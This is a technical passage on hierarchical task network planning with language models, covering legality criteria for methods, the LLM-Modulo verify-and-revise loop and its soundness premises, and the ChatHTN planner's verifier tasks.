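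The verifier is working correctly in both cases. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) describes compound tasks in standard HTN planning as "just names". Nothing in the formalism connects the name truckTransport to a package arriving anywhere. Renaming the task "task17" throughout both files would not change any verdict. A passed check shows that the plan follows the methods. A reader who takes it to mean that the package has been transported is relying on the English words in the task's name, which the verifier never interprets.

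Sometimes a later action exposes the mistake. In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026), which uses a similar transport domain, a transfer between cities consists of a truck journey to an airport, a flight and a second truck journey. With the faulty method, the package would still be in the first truck when it was time to load the plane. If loading the plane requires the package to be at the airport, the planner finds no plan and someone will investigate. But no action follows the second truck journey, so if only the method for that journey lacked the unload step, the verifier would accept the plan.

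### Declared effects and legality criteria

The usual remedy is to declare preconditions and effects for compound tasks, as Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do for truckTransport. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition* does the same for every task, following HTN-MAKER, a 2008 system for learning methods. A planner can then test the declared effects after each decomposition. One can also check each method against its task's declarations once, when the method is written.

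A rule for such a check is called a legality criterion. Bercher and colleagues compared several from the planning literature. Under the weakest, downward compatibility, every precondition of the task must appear in each method as a precondition of some step, without another step in the method already supplying it. Every effect of the task must also appear as an effect of some step. For example, truckTransport has the preconditions at(p, s) and sameCity(s, d) and the declared effect at(p, d). Even this criterion catches the missing unload, because neither loadTruck nor drive adds at(p, d).

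It doesn't catch a method that unloads the package and then loads it again. The unload step adds at(p, d), and downward compatibility ignores the fact that the next step deletes it. Stricter criteria differ on this method:

| Criterion | Main requirement on the method | Load, drive | Load, drive, unload, load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward compatibility | Some step has each declared precondition, and some step has each declared effect | Rejected | Accepted |
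| Young and colleagues | Also, a chain of steps connects each declared precondition to an effect, and each effect to a precondition | Rejected | Accepted |
| Yang | No step may undo a declared effect after the step that achieves it, and steps may not destroy each other's preconditions | Rejected | Rejected |
| Biundo and Schattenberg | Whenever the task's preconditions hold and the steps can run, the declared effects hold at the end | Rejected | Rejected |
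| Russell and Norvig | No later step undoes a declared effect, and the task declares every precondition that its steps don't achieve themselves | Rejected | Rejected |

Each of the middle three implies downward compatibility, but they don't form a simple ranking. Yang's criterion accepts some methods that can run only if another task supplies a missing fact halfway through. Biundo and Schattenberg's criterion rejects a method if no single starting state allows all its steps to run. Young and colleagues thought Yang's ban on conflicting steps was too strict and required only that each precondition contribute to an effect.

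The strict criteria can also reject correct methods. Biundo and Schattenberg require the task's preconditions to be among those of the method's first step. The method truckTransportM is correct but fails this test because its first step, loadTruck, doesn't require sameCity(s, d). It passes if HDDL's extra action for the method preconditions counts as the first step, because that action requires both of the task's preconditions.

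Under Russell and Norvig's criterion, truckTransport would have to declare a truck at the source as a precondition, because loadTruck needs one there and no earlier step provides it. If a second method first fetched the truck from elsewhere, the task would have to declare that method's requirements too. With only one truck, these preconditions would require it to be in two places at once. Bercher and colleagues left this criterion out of their formal analysis because it can give a task preconditions that some of its methods never use.

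Even a method that passes a strict criterion may not achieve its declared effects in the finished plan. For example, a larger task should end with the truck at the depot and the package in the shop. Its method drives the truck from a garage to the depot and then calls truckTransport, which declares only that the package moves. But truckTransport's own method drives the truck to the shop, so the truck doesn't end up at the depot. Biundo and Schattenberg's criterion still accepts the larger method because it uses only the declared effects of a compound subtask.

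What the criteria can catch also depends on the declarations. Bercher and colleagues prove that any standard HTN problem can be rewritten to satisfy the first four criteria in the table without changing its solutions. The rewritten problem declares no preconditions or effects for compound tasks, so the methods have almost nothing to violate. If a language model writes both the methods and the declarations, a legality check compares two parts of its output. The check can catch a careless omission from one part, but it misses the error if the model leaves out both the unload step and the effect at(p, d), because the two parts agree. Bercher and colleagues claim only that legality criteria can help "to rule out some of the modeling flaws".

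### With and without a state goal

A state goal limits the harm that a bad method can do. Let $A$ be the action schemas, $H$ the methods, $T$ the initial tasks and $G$ the goal. Since derivability is an additional condition on top of the classical ones,

$$Sol_{HTN}(A, H, s_0, T, G) \subseteq Sol(A, s_0, G)$$

Every plan that solves the hierarchical problem also solves the classical problem with the same actions and goal, even if the methods are badly wrong. So if the actions and starting state are right, and nothing interferes during execution, every accepted plan reaches the goal.

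With at(pkg1, shop) added as a goal in the missing-unload example, the verifier rejects the plan load, drive because the package isn't in the shop at the end. The planner then reports that no plan exists, which makes the permissive error visible as a failure. With this goal check, a team that has trusted action schemas and a trusted goal can let a language model write the methods without risking a plan that misses the goal.

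Methods can still exclude good plans, as truckTransportM does when the truck starts at the shop and no other method can fetch it. They can also violate a required procedure. Suppose company rules require the driver to weigh the truck after loading, but the method omits this step. The package still reaches the shop, so the goal holds and the check passes. Adding weighed(truck1) to the goal would force the plan to include a weighing, but the driver could do it before loading unless loadTruck deletes that fact. A goal describes only the final state, so it can enforce the order of events only if the actions record that order in the state.

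Without a state goal, the methods and the initial tasks are the only specification of the job. The verifier checks the plan against the methods, so it can't detect an error in the methods themselves. Testing the model on plans already known to be correct can help find such errors. Lin and colleagues mention this use of verification, in which a rejected plan points to a flaw in the domain model. In the missing-unload example, a dispatcher who submits load, drive, unload will see the plan rejected and learn that something is wrong.

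This test does not detect the faulty method if the domain model also contains the correct one. The dispatcher's plan passes because the correct method produces it, but the faulty method's plan (load, drive) passes too. An optimal planner will always choose the faulty method because its plan has two actions rather than three. A state goal of at(pkg1, shop) would exclude that plan.

For some jobs, however, a condition on the final state can't fully specify the task. A truck that has to drive to the shop and return to the depot ends where it started. The goal at(truck1, depot) is already true before the truck moves, so a method with no steps would satisfy it. Unless the actions also record the visit, only the method can require the truck to go to the shop.

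## The LLM-Modulo argument and its premises

A validator returns the same verdict on a plan whether a planner, a dispatcher or a language model wrote it. Kambhampati and colleagues rely on this in LLM-Modulo, which puts a language model in a loop with external critics.

### The loop

The language model proposes a candidate plan for the problem, and the critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action's preconditions hold and whether there is enough time and fuel. For a PDDL problem, VAL can serve as the hard critic, using the domain file. Soft critics judge style and how well the plan matches the user's preferences.

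Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to be a soft critic but not a hard one, because nothing guarantees that its verdicts are right. They cite tests in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. When GPT-4 also judged its own answers, the results were worse than its first attempts, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them.

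A critic can reject a plan without explanation, report one error, list all the errors or suggest a repair. A controller combines the critics' feedback into one prompt, which the language model uses to propose the next candidate plan. The loop returns a plan once every hard critic accepts it, or stops after a fixed number of rounds.

In the single-package delivery, the language model might first propose "drive, load, unload" and then "load, drive". VAL rejects the first plan because a precondition is not met and the second because it does not reach the goal. It accepts the third candidate, "load, drive, unload".

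People take part outside the loop. Experts help build the domain model "once per domain", and users fill gaps in the problem description once per problem. They don't prompt the language model between rounds, because that would take too much time and a person who knows what a good plan looks like could unintentionally give away the answer.

A planner with the same domain file could solve the delivery problem without guessing. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that this takes far less computation whenever a planner can handle the problem. They propose the loop for problems whose requirements can't be expressed in a planner's input language. Critics are easier to combine than planners, and a critic can also be a simulator or a person. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the arrangement to NASA mission planning, where each reviewer can at most report "no objection" from their own point of view.

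### From an accepted plan to a working plan

The case for relying on the loop's output has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model's plans may be wrong, so something has to check them.
2. The hard critics are sound: they accept a plan only if it solves the problem according to the domain model.
3. The domain model is faithful: a plan that solves the problem in the model also works in the real domain.
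4. Therefore, the plans that the loop returns work.

Let $M$ be the domain model and $M^*$ the real domain, and assume again that the starting state and the goal are right and that nothing interferes. Then, for a plan $\pi$,

$$\pi \text{ accepted} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \in Sol(M, s_0, G) \subseteq Sol(M^*, s_0, G)$$

Sound critics accept only plans that are valid in the domain model, and if the model is faithful, those plans also work in the world. This guarantee does not depend on language models being unreliable, although their unreliability is a reason to build the loop. A program that produced random sequences of actions would have the same guarantee, though it might never produce a plan that passed.

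The argument requires only that the model has no permissive errors, not that it is fully faithful, because restrictive errors shrink $Sol(M)$ and preserve the inclusion. With several hard critics, the loop returns only plans that all of them accept. A requirement that no critic checks has the same effect as a missing precondition. For example, if VAL checks where the truck and the packages are but no critic checks the weight of the load, the loop can return a plan that overloads the truck.

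Kambhampati and colleagues state the soundness claim carefully. They write that the framework inherits its soundness from the hard critics, and that a plan that has passed VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model". Both claims cover only membership in $Sol(M)$. Some later papers from the same group state the guarantee more strongly. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) write in the abstract of *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* that "every output generated is guaranteed correct", and later explain this as meaning that the critics deem every returned solution correct.

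### Expert sign-off

The faithfulness premise depends on domain experts. In the procedure that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, these experts elicit a PDDL model from a language model, criticise it and approve it. VAL then checks every later plan against that model, so every verdict depends on the experts' judgement.

Guan and colleagues, whose 2023 study is the framework's main example of such a procedure, acknowledge the risk. In an appendix on broader impact, they write that people remain in charge of verifying the extracted domain models and may accidentally certify an incorrect one, which would lead to undesirable plans and behaviour later. They also don't expect reviewers to catch every factual error by reading a model, because some people become aware of a constraint only when they see a plan that violates it.

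Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using accepted plans as training data for the language model, since the critics have filtered out the bad ones. But if the domain model contains a permissive error, plans that rely on it would pass the critics and enter the training data as correct examples.

### How feedback can make a good plan worse

An optimal planner exploits permissive errors because they allow shorter plans. A language model that proposes plans from common sense is less likely to do so. In the two-package problem, where drive lacks its delete effect, the model would probably propose the six actions that work, including the drive back to the depot, and VAL would accept them.

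Now add a second mistake. The problem file lists sameCity(depot, shop) but leaves out sameCity(shop, depot). This error is restrictive, because it forbids a drive that the truck can make. The language model proposes the same correct plan:

| Step | Action | Verdict in the first round | After the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loadTruck(truck1, pkg1, depot) | passes | kept |
| 2 | drive(truck1, depot, shop) | passes | kept |
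| 3 | unloadTruck(truck1, pkg1, shop) | passes | kept |
| 4 | loadTruck(truck1, pkg2, shop) | passes | kept |
| 5 | drive(truck1, shop, depot) | rejected: sameCity(shop, depot) doesn't hold | removed |
| 6 | unloadTruck(truck1, pkg2, depot) | not reached | kept |

No action can make sameCity(shop, depot) true, so removing the drive is a natural response to the feedback. VAL accepts the revised plan because in the faulty model the truck never left the depot. In the real domain the truck is still at the shop, so the last action fails. The critic has rejected a working plan and led the language model to a failing one, even though VAL applied the rules correctly in both rounds.

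### What the experiments tested

The published tests of LLM-Modulo date mainly from 2023 and 2024, and newer language models have surpassed the ones they used, so their success rates are out of date. The test designs still matter because they determine which premises the results can support.

In the earliest test that Kambhampati and colleagues report, GPT-4 proposed plans and VAL returned the errors it found, for up to 15 rounds. For each of three domains, the researchers chose 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed at its first attempt. The loop solved 82% of the problems in Blocks World, where a robot arm restacks blocks, and 70% in Logistics, which involves trucks and aeroplanes. It solved only about 10% in a version of Blocks World that kept the same structure but used misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. GPT-4 rarely came up with plausible plans for those problems.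 Every plan that the loop returned, in all three domains, had passed VAL.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to travel itineraries. Each of 180 requests gave conditions such as dates and a budget. The critics reused the constraints from the benchmark, a published set of test problems with its own scoring rules. Some constraints were hard, such as the budget, and others were "commonsense", such as not repeating a restaurant. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6% within ten rounds.

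They also ran the loop with some of the critics switched off. With only the hard-constraint critics active, 5.6% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's final itineraries (about ten) met all the hard constraints, but only 1.6% (about three) met every constraint in the benchmark. Most of the plans that satisfied the active critics therefore broke a constraint that no active critic was checking.

In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight of the critics, including those for budget and room type. After small repairs to syntax and function calls, they performed as well as the existing ones. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a language model could also, with light human supervision, list the critics the travel problem needed. These results are encouraging, but the researchers could recognise a good critic because they had the benchmark's version to compare it with. In a new domain there is no such version, and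 if the language model leaves a critic off the list, a reviewer has no faulty code to find.

The study of compound architectures covered travel itineraries and three other scheduling tasks. Gundawar and colleagues again took the critics from the benchmarks' own code. The human-written scorer for calendar problems had a restrictive error, which the researchers corrected. The scorer compared each answer with a single reference answer, although some problems had several valid meeting times.

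Their meeting-planning task shows a different gap. The goal is to meet as many friends as possible in the available time, but the critics check only the plan's format and whether each meeting is feasible. A schedule for meeting one friend would pass even if meeting five were possible.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocks World problems unaided, but only about 24% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps. Paired with a sound verifier, it solved 98.2% of the harder set within seven rounds. They concluded that such models are much better generators but "still fallible".

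The table gives a selection of the results.

| Test | Language model | Without critics | With critics | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, 50 failed problems | GPT-4 | 0% by selection | 82% | up to 15 |
| Logistics, 50 failed problems | GPT-4 | 0% by selection | 70% | up to 15 |
| Travel itineraries, 180 requests | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% | up to 10 |
| Trips through several cities, 1,600 problems | GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40.0% | up to 10 |
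| Calendar scheduling, 1,000 problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9% | 88.8% | up to 10 |
| Blocks World, 110 long problems | o1-preview | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles), 55 problems | o1-preview | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 |
| Travel itineraries, 180 requests | o1-preview | 10% | 65% | 10 |

These gains are evidence that feedback helps a language model find an acceptable plan. They can't support the faithfulness premise, because the tests assumed it. The Blocks World file defines which moves are legal, so VAL can't be wrong about them. In the travel tests, the same rules were used to critique itineraries and to decide whether they succeeded, so a mistake in a rule would have affected both in the same way and would not have shown up in the results.

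The loop also can't establish that a problem has no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocks World problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 as unsolvable and produced full plans for 54. A sound critic would reject all those plans, but the loop would then run out of rounds, as it does on a solvable problem that is too hard for the language model.

### Language models that plan without help

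Newer models have made it hard to defend the claim, which opens the position paper's title, that language models can't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with planners on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Some were far larger than the usual test problems, with up to 477 blocks. The language models received the PDDL files but no tools, and VAL checked their plans. The planners had 30 minutes per problem.

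| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner tested) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Random names replaced every meaningful word in the files, which makes no difference to a planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with the random names, although its reasoning showed that it often recognised familiar domains such as Sokoban. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

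Other recent results vary more. On four datasets from *PlanBench*, an easier and widely used set of planning tests, Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% both unaided and with a PDDL pipeline, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided than with the pipeline, where it scored 100% on three of the four. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed progressively more of the predicates in Blocks World and changed nothing else. Their language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Some current models therefore still depend heavily on familiar words.

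None of this affects the soundness claim, because the derivation contains no premise about how well the language model plans. A better planner makes the loop faster and gives the critics fewer bad plans to reject. Corrêa and colleagues still discarded every plan that failed VAL, since a language model's plans aren't guaranteed to be valid. Without that check, a user of Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't have known which of its answers were among the 245 valid ones.

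A strong language model can also leave the search to a planner. Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, gave two open-weight language models a finished domain model and asked them only to describe each problem, step by step, through calls to planning software. Across 2,550 problems in three domains, 98–100% of the descriptions matched the reference and 99–100% of the resulting plans were valid.

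In all these tests of planning ability, the researchers gave the language model the rules of the domain, and a plan was wrong if it broke those rules or failed to reach the stated goal. The results provide little evidence about whether the same model, if it had to write the "drive" action itself, would remember to specify that a truck is no longer at the depot after driving away. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing what actions require and change from assembling actions into a plan. Progress on assembling plans doesn't supply the missing evidence for the faithfulness premise.

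### Checking a domain model is a different problem

LLM-Modulo is a generate-then-verify method, in which an unreliable source proposes answers and a reliable test selects among them. This approach is attractive when testing an answer is much easier than finding one, as it is for classical plans.

VAL verifies a plan by comparing it with a domain model. For a program to verify a language model's proposed domain model in the same way, it would need a second, trusted model of the same domain. Anyone who had that trusted model could give it to the planner and discard the first. If a language model wrote the second model too, that model would also need checking. The checking must eventually rely on something other than a formal model, such as an expert's knowledge or a record of what real trucks did.

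The puzzles that researchers often use to demonstrate external checking avoid this difficulty. In the 24 puzzle, for example, a player combines four numbers to make 24, so a checker can implement the puzzle's definition and test an answer with arithmetic. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that verifiers for other problems can take substantial work to write, and that someone also has to write any simulator used in place of a verifier. In a delivery problem, however, whether a truck can drive from one city to another depends on roads, permits and trucks, so no definition can settle it.

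Partial tests of a domain model exist, such as trying it on plans known to work. They can show that the model is wrong, but passing them doesn't establish that every precondition and effect is right. Generate-then-verify therefore gives a strong guarantee for plans relative to a domain model and a much weaker one for the domain model itself.

### When plan and domain model share a mistake

A second objection applies when one language model writes both the plans and the domain model. A critic is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the source it checks. But the same mistake, that trucks can drive anywhere, may lead the language model both to propose driving to another city and to leave sameCity out of the preconditions of drive. VAL then accepts the bad plan because the domain model it uses contains the same mistake.

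The following numbers are invented and only illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that 30% of a language model's plans are wrong. If the critic misses 10% of the wrong plans, then

$$0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$$

so 3% of all candidates are bad plans that slip through. If shared mistakes raise the share of missed plans to 60%, the result is

$$0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18$$

or 18%. The language model plans no worse in the second case, but six times as many bad plans get past the critic.

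The share of bad plans is slightly higher among the plans the loop returns, because the loop replaces rejected candidates. If the critic accepts every correct plan and each new candidate is equally likely to be wrong, the critic accepts 70 good plans and either 3 or 18 bad ones out of every 100 candidates. Bad plans then make up about 4% of the returned plans in the first case (3 of 73) and about 20% in the second (18 of 88).

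A miss rate of 60% could arise if, out of 100 plans, 12 were wrong because the language model put actions in the wrong order and 18 because it misunderstood the domain. The critic would catch all 12 ordering mistakes, since the domain model requires a truck to be at the depot to load there. It would miss the other 18 wrong plans because the domain model contains the same misunderstandings.

If a newer language model stops making ordering mistakes but keeps its misunderstandings, only 18 of the 100 plans are wrong, but the critic passes all 18. As many bad plans reach the user as before, even though the model plans better. The unaided results above make this possibility more relevant, because they measure progress in ordering actions under given rules.

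How often mistakes coincide is an empirical question. A language model may leave out a condition when it writes a plan but still mention it when asked what an action requires. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) offers some indirect evidence against the objection. In that study, language models judged action sequences for agents that carry out physical tasks, and they generally did best on plans they had written themselves. If shared blind spots were the main problem, we would expect them to do worst on their own plans.

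But these judges read plans directly and didn't write domain models. They also made mistakes: one missed about a third of the errors in human-written plans, and Gemini 2.5 found 84–89% of the errors it was supposed to find. Having a different language model write the domain model may reduce the overlap, but only where the two language models make different mistakes.

### Written once, used many times

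The best reply to this objection builds on Guan and colleagues' point that people correct a domain model once but would have to inspect every plan. The three delivery schemas contain 12 entries: six preconditions, three add effects and three delete effects. A reviewer has to consider these and ask what is missing. Reviewing 1,000 delivery plans instead would mean reading at least 3,000 actions.

A domain model is also easier to repair. If a language model plans directly and sends a truck to an unreachable city, correcting that plan doesn't prevent the same mistake in the next one. Adding sameCity to the preconditions of the drive action prevents it in every later plan. Suppose the bad plans in the invented example, 18% of the total, all come from this omission. Over 1,000 deliveries, 180 would fail if nobody noticed the cause, but only one would fail if a dispatcher traced the first failure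 to the drive action and repaired the schema before the next delivery.

Reuse also makes an undetected error more harmful, so the strength of the reply depends on whether someone finds the error before it does much damage.

That is most likely in a stable domain with a small model, where failures are easy to see and do little harm, and the reviewer knows the work firsthand. Stability matters because a precondition that was right last year can be wrong after a change in the rules or the equipment. A delivery company that tries a new domain model on a few trucks comes close to meeting these conditions. The reply is much weaker when even the first failure would be unacceptable, as with a spacecraft or a dangerous chemical process, because repairing the model afterwards would be too late.

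The reviewer also needs knowledge that doesn't come from the language model. If asked whether its own schemas are complete, the model may repeat its original mistake and appear to confirm them. Even independent reviewers may miss omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed chains of reasoning, found that omissions were the hardest errors for both human readers and language models to detect. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, an omission doesn't appear in the text. Missing preconditions and missing delete effects are both omissions, and both are permissive.

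Finally, the reply assumes that the domain model is written once. If a language model writes a new one for every problem, each domain model serves only one plan, and reviewing it can take longer than reviewing the plan. The assumption also fails when a planner gets a new method from a language model during a search and uses it immediately, because an expert has no finished domain model to approve before planning begins.

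## A soundness proof with decompositions from a language model: ChatHTN

ChatHTN is a planner that searches through hand-written methods and asks ChatGPT for a decomposition when those methods don't lead to a plan. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that the planner is sound no matter how bad ChatGPT's answers are. The proof's practical value depends on the actions, the declared effects of the compound tasks and the starting state, all of which people wrote by hand.

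### The algorithm

The planner keeps a current state, a list of remaining tasks and the plan so far. It always works on the first task in the list:

1. If the task is an action and its preconditions hold, the planner applies it to the state, adds it to the plan and moves on. If they don't hold, this branch of the search fails.
2. If the task is compound, the planner tries each applicable method in turn. It replaces the task with the method's subtasks, followed by a verifier task, and continues with the new list.
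3. If no method leads to a plan, the planner asks ChatGPT to break the task into actions. It replaces the task with these actions, again followed by a verifier task. If that fails too, the branch fails.

A verifier task is an action with no effects, whose preconditions are the declared effects of the compound task. It changes nothing, but the search can't get past it unless those effects hold. When the list is empty, the planner returns the plan. (The published pseudocode returns an empty plan here, evidently a slip for the plan built so far.)

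Each query to ChatGPT consists of two prompts. The first contains the actions as Python functions, the current state, and the task's preconditions and declared effects. It asks for a step-by-step breakdown of the task and forbids inventing new actions. The second asks ChatGPT to match its answer to the available actions and list them in a machine-readable format. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that two small requests worked better than one large one. In each query, ChatGPT decomposes only one task in one state, whereas in other work, such as *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025), a language model writes a whole hierarchy.

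Suppose the delivery domain has no method for truckTransport, and ChatGPT forgets to unload the package:

| First task in the list | What the planner checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| truckTransport(pkg1, depot, shop) | Is there an applicable method? | No, so ChatGPT supplies load and drive |
| loadTruck(truck1, pkg1, depot) | at(truck1, depot), at(pkg1, depot) | Both hold; the package is now in the truck |
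| drive(truck1, depot, shop) | at(truck1, depot), sameCity(depot, shop) | Both hold; the truck is now at the shop |
| Verifier task for truckTransport | at(pkg1, shop) | Doesn't hold, so the branch fails |

The planner discards the two actions and has nothing else to try, so it reports that it found no plan. If ChatGPT includes the unload on another attempt, at(pkg1, shop) holds at the end and the planner returns the plan. An ordinary HTN verifier accepts the same faulty decomposition if it comes from a method and the problem has no state goal.

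### The soundness argument

The planner returns a plan only when no tasks remain. Every compound task that it decomposed put a verifier task on the list, so all those verifier tasks must have passed. Let $\mathit{eff}(t)$ be the declared effects of a compound task $t$, and $s_t$ the planner's state once the actions for $t$ are complete. For every compound task in a returned plan,

$$\mathit{eff}(t) \subseteq s_t$$

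The planner also added each action only when its preconditions held. The argument doesn't depend on where a decomposition came from, so it applies to both ChatGPT's decompositions and hand-written ones.

This property differs from soundness in standard HTN planning, because the plan needn't be derivable from the hand-written methods. Suppose the truck must be weighed, but only the method for truckTransport includes this step, and the scale is broken. The method fails, and an ordinary HTN planner correctly reports that the rules allow no plan. ChatHTN instead queries ChatGPT, which may return load, drive and unload. The verifier task passes because the declared effect covers only the package's location. ChatHTN therefore suits domains whose methods are advice about how to do a job, but not those whose methods are rules that every plan must follow.

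The guarantee also applies only to the moment when each task ends. If the list contains two deliveries, the actions for the second may move the first package away, and the plan still counts as satisfying both tasks. To prevent this, an author can make both deliveries subtasks of a larger task that declares both final locations as effects. The larger task's verifier task comes last and checks both locations together.

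### When the hand-written parts are wrong

Suppose a language model also writes the task declarations and gives truckTransport the effect that a truck is at the destination. The verifier task then accepts load and drive, or even drive alone, which leaves the package at the depot. ChatHTN also puts the declared effects in its prompt, so the prompt gives ChatGPT the wrong goal.

A declaration can also be too strict. If it required truckTransport to end with the truck back at the depot, the correct hand-written method truckTransportM would fail its verifier task, and the planner would query ChatGPT unnecessarily.

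If an action is defined incorrectly, the verifier task may check a state that doesn't match the real one. Suppose loadTruck lacks the precondition that the truck and the package are in the same place, and the truck is at the shop while the package is at the depot. ChatGPT, which is given the faulty definition, proposes loading the package and then unloading it at the shop. In the planner's state, the package moves from the depot to the truck and then to the shop, although the truck never leaves the shop. The verifier task passes because at(pkg1, shop) holds in that state. A wrong starting state can cause a similar failure. If the planner's state puts the truck at the depot but it is really at the garage, a plan that begins by loading it at the depot fails at the first step.

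Even when the actions, declarations and starting state are all correct, a decomposition can have effects that nobody asked for. ChatHTN's declared effects originate in HTN-MAKER. In his dissertation on that system, *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks*, Hogg (2011) notes that these effects don't completely specify how a task changes the state. Different ways of doing the task have different side effects.

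For example, a second package, which the shop didn't order, might be waiting at the depot. ChatGPT could load both packages, drive to the shop and unload both. The verifier task would pass because the first package has arrived. The planner's state would correctly show the second package at the shop, but the verifier task doesn't check where that package is. An author could add at(pkg2, depot) to the declared effects, but would have to do the same for everything else that should stay in place.

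### Tests in three domains

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN in a logistics domain with trucks and aeroplanes, a household domain in which a robot cleans and organises rooms, and a search-and-rescue domain in which a drone finds survivors and takes them to safety. For each domain, they chose one problem whose solution involved every compound task. With all the methods in place, the planner solved each problem without calling ChatGPT.

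They then removed methods, either one at a time or all the methods for one task at once. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so they gave ChatHTN up to five attempts at each problem. They also made each problem impossible by removing a necessary condition. The table groups their results by domain.

| Domain | Cases with methods removed | Solved without ChatGPT | Solved with ChatGPT, first attempt | Solved with ChatGPT, later attempt | Impossible problem |
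|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 11 | 3 | 4 | 4 | No plan, 4 queries |
| Household robot | 14 | 1 | 13 | 0 | No plan, 3 queries |
| Search and rescue | 15 | 4 | 10 | 1 | No plan, 4 queries |

In some cases ChatHTN did not query ChatGPT, because the missing method covered only a special situation, such as a task whose effects already held. The top-level logistics task was the hardest. When it had no methods, ChatGPT had to write the entire plan as a list of actions, and ChatHTN succeeded only on the fourth attempt. When only one of the task's methods was missing, ChatHTN once needed all five attempts.

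All 40 cases ended in a plan, but each domain had only one problem, so this is weak evidence about how often ChatHTN would succeed elsewhere. The tests used GPT-4-turbo, which is now old, and cost about $30 per domain. On the impossible problems, which test soundness more directly, ChatGPT still proposed actions, but the planner rejected every proposal.

These tests used hand-written actions and declarations, so they don't show what happens when a language model writes those too. Repeated attempts are safe as long as the actions and declarations are correct, because the planner rejects each bad answer. If an action has a permissive error, each further attempt gives ChatGPT another chance to produce a sequence that passes only because of that error.

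### Good methods that fail together

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues had hand-written methods that produced correct plans on their own, even without verifier tasks. To their surprise, when ChatGPT supplied some of the decompositions, the combined plan sometimes failed to achieve a task, even if most decompositions came from the hand-written methods. They therefore added verifier tasks after hand-written methods too.

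Hogg gives an example of how this can happen, using methods that HTN-MAKER could learn from example plans. The task is to build a pile with block A on B and B on C. One method puts B on C and then calls the smaller task of putting A on B. A method for the smaller task, learned from a different example, moves B from C to the table and then puts A on B. This achieves the smaller task, but B is no longer on C. A verifier task for the whole pile detects the problem because it checks both that A is on B and that B is on C.

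Hogg thought such cases were very rare in real domains, and none of the verifier tasks in his experiments failed. ChatGPT's decompositions made the problem matter in practice. They also caused infinite loops in the planner, so the software now abandons a branch when the same task recurs in the same state.

### Turning an answer into a method

ChatHTN doesn't keep ChatGPT's answers, so if it has five packages to deliver and no method for truckTransport, it has to query ChatGPT five times. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025) extended the planner to turn each successful decomposition into a reusable method. A query takes several seconds, while applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds by their account.

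Learning begins only after the verifier task has passed. ChatGPT's actions become the new method's subtasks, and the planner has to work out the preconditions under which the same actions would succeed again. It does this by goal regression, which starts from the declared effects and goes backwards through the actions. If $g$ is the set of conditions that must hold after action $a$, the conditions that must hold before it are

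$$regr(g, a) = (g \setminus add(a)) \cup pre(a)$$

Conditions that the action itself makes true drop out, and its preconditions come in. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, define this step only for an action that adds something in $g$ and deletes nothing in it. For the delivery, regression gives:

| Going back through | Conditions that must hold beforehand |
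|---|---|
| (end of the plan) | at(pkg1, shop) |
| unloadTruck(truck1, pkg1, shop) | at(truck1, shop), at(pkg1, truck1) |
| drive(truck1, depot, shop) | at(pkg1, truck1), at(truck1, depot), sameCity(depot, shop) |
| loadTruck(truck1, pkg1, depot) | at(pkg1, depot), at(truck1, depot), sameCity(depot, shop) |

The planner then replaces each object with a variable: truck1 with ?t, pkg1 with ?p, depot with ?s and shop with ?d. The result is the hand-written method truckTransportM. The calculation doesn't use facts about other packages and trucks, so the method also works in states where those facts differ.

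Xu and Muñoz-Avila compared the planner with and without learning in logistics and search and rescue, again using GPT-4-turbo. Each logistics problem involved five deliveries among three cities, and successful plans had about 50 to 80 actions. Each rescue problem had one drone and five survivors. For each domain they generated ten random problems, removed one method at a time, and ran each combination of problem and missing method three times. There were eight logistics methods and nine rescue methods, so each version of the planner had 240 logistics runs and 270 rescue runs. They deleted the learned methods after each problem, so learning could only help when tasks recurred within the same problem.

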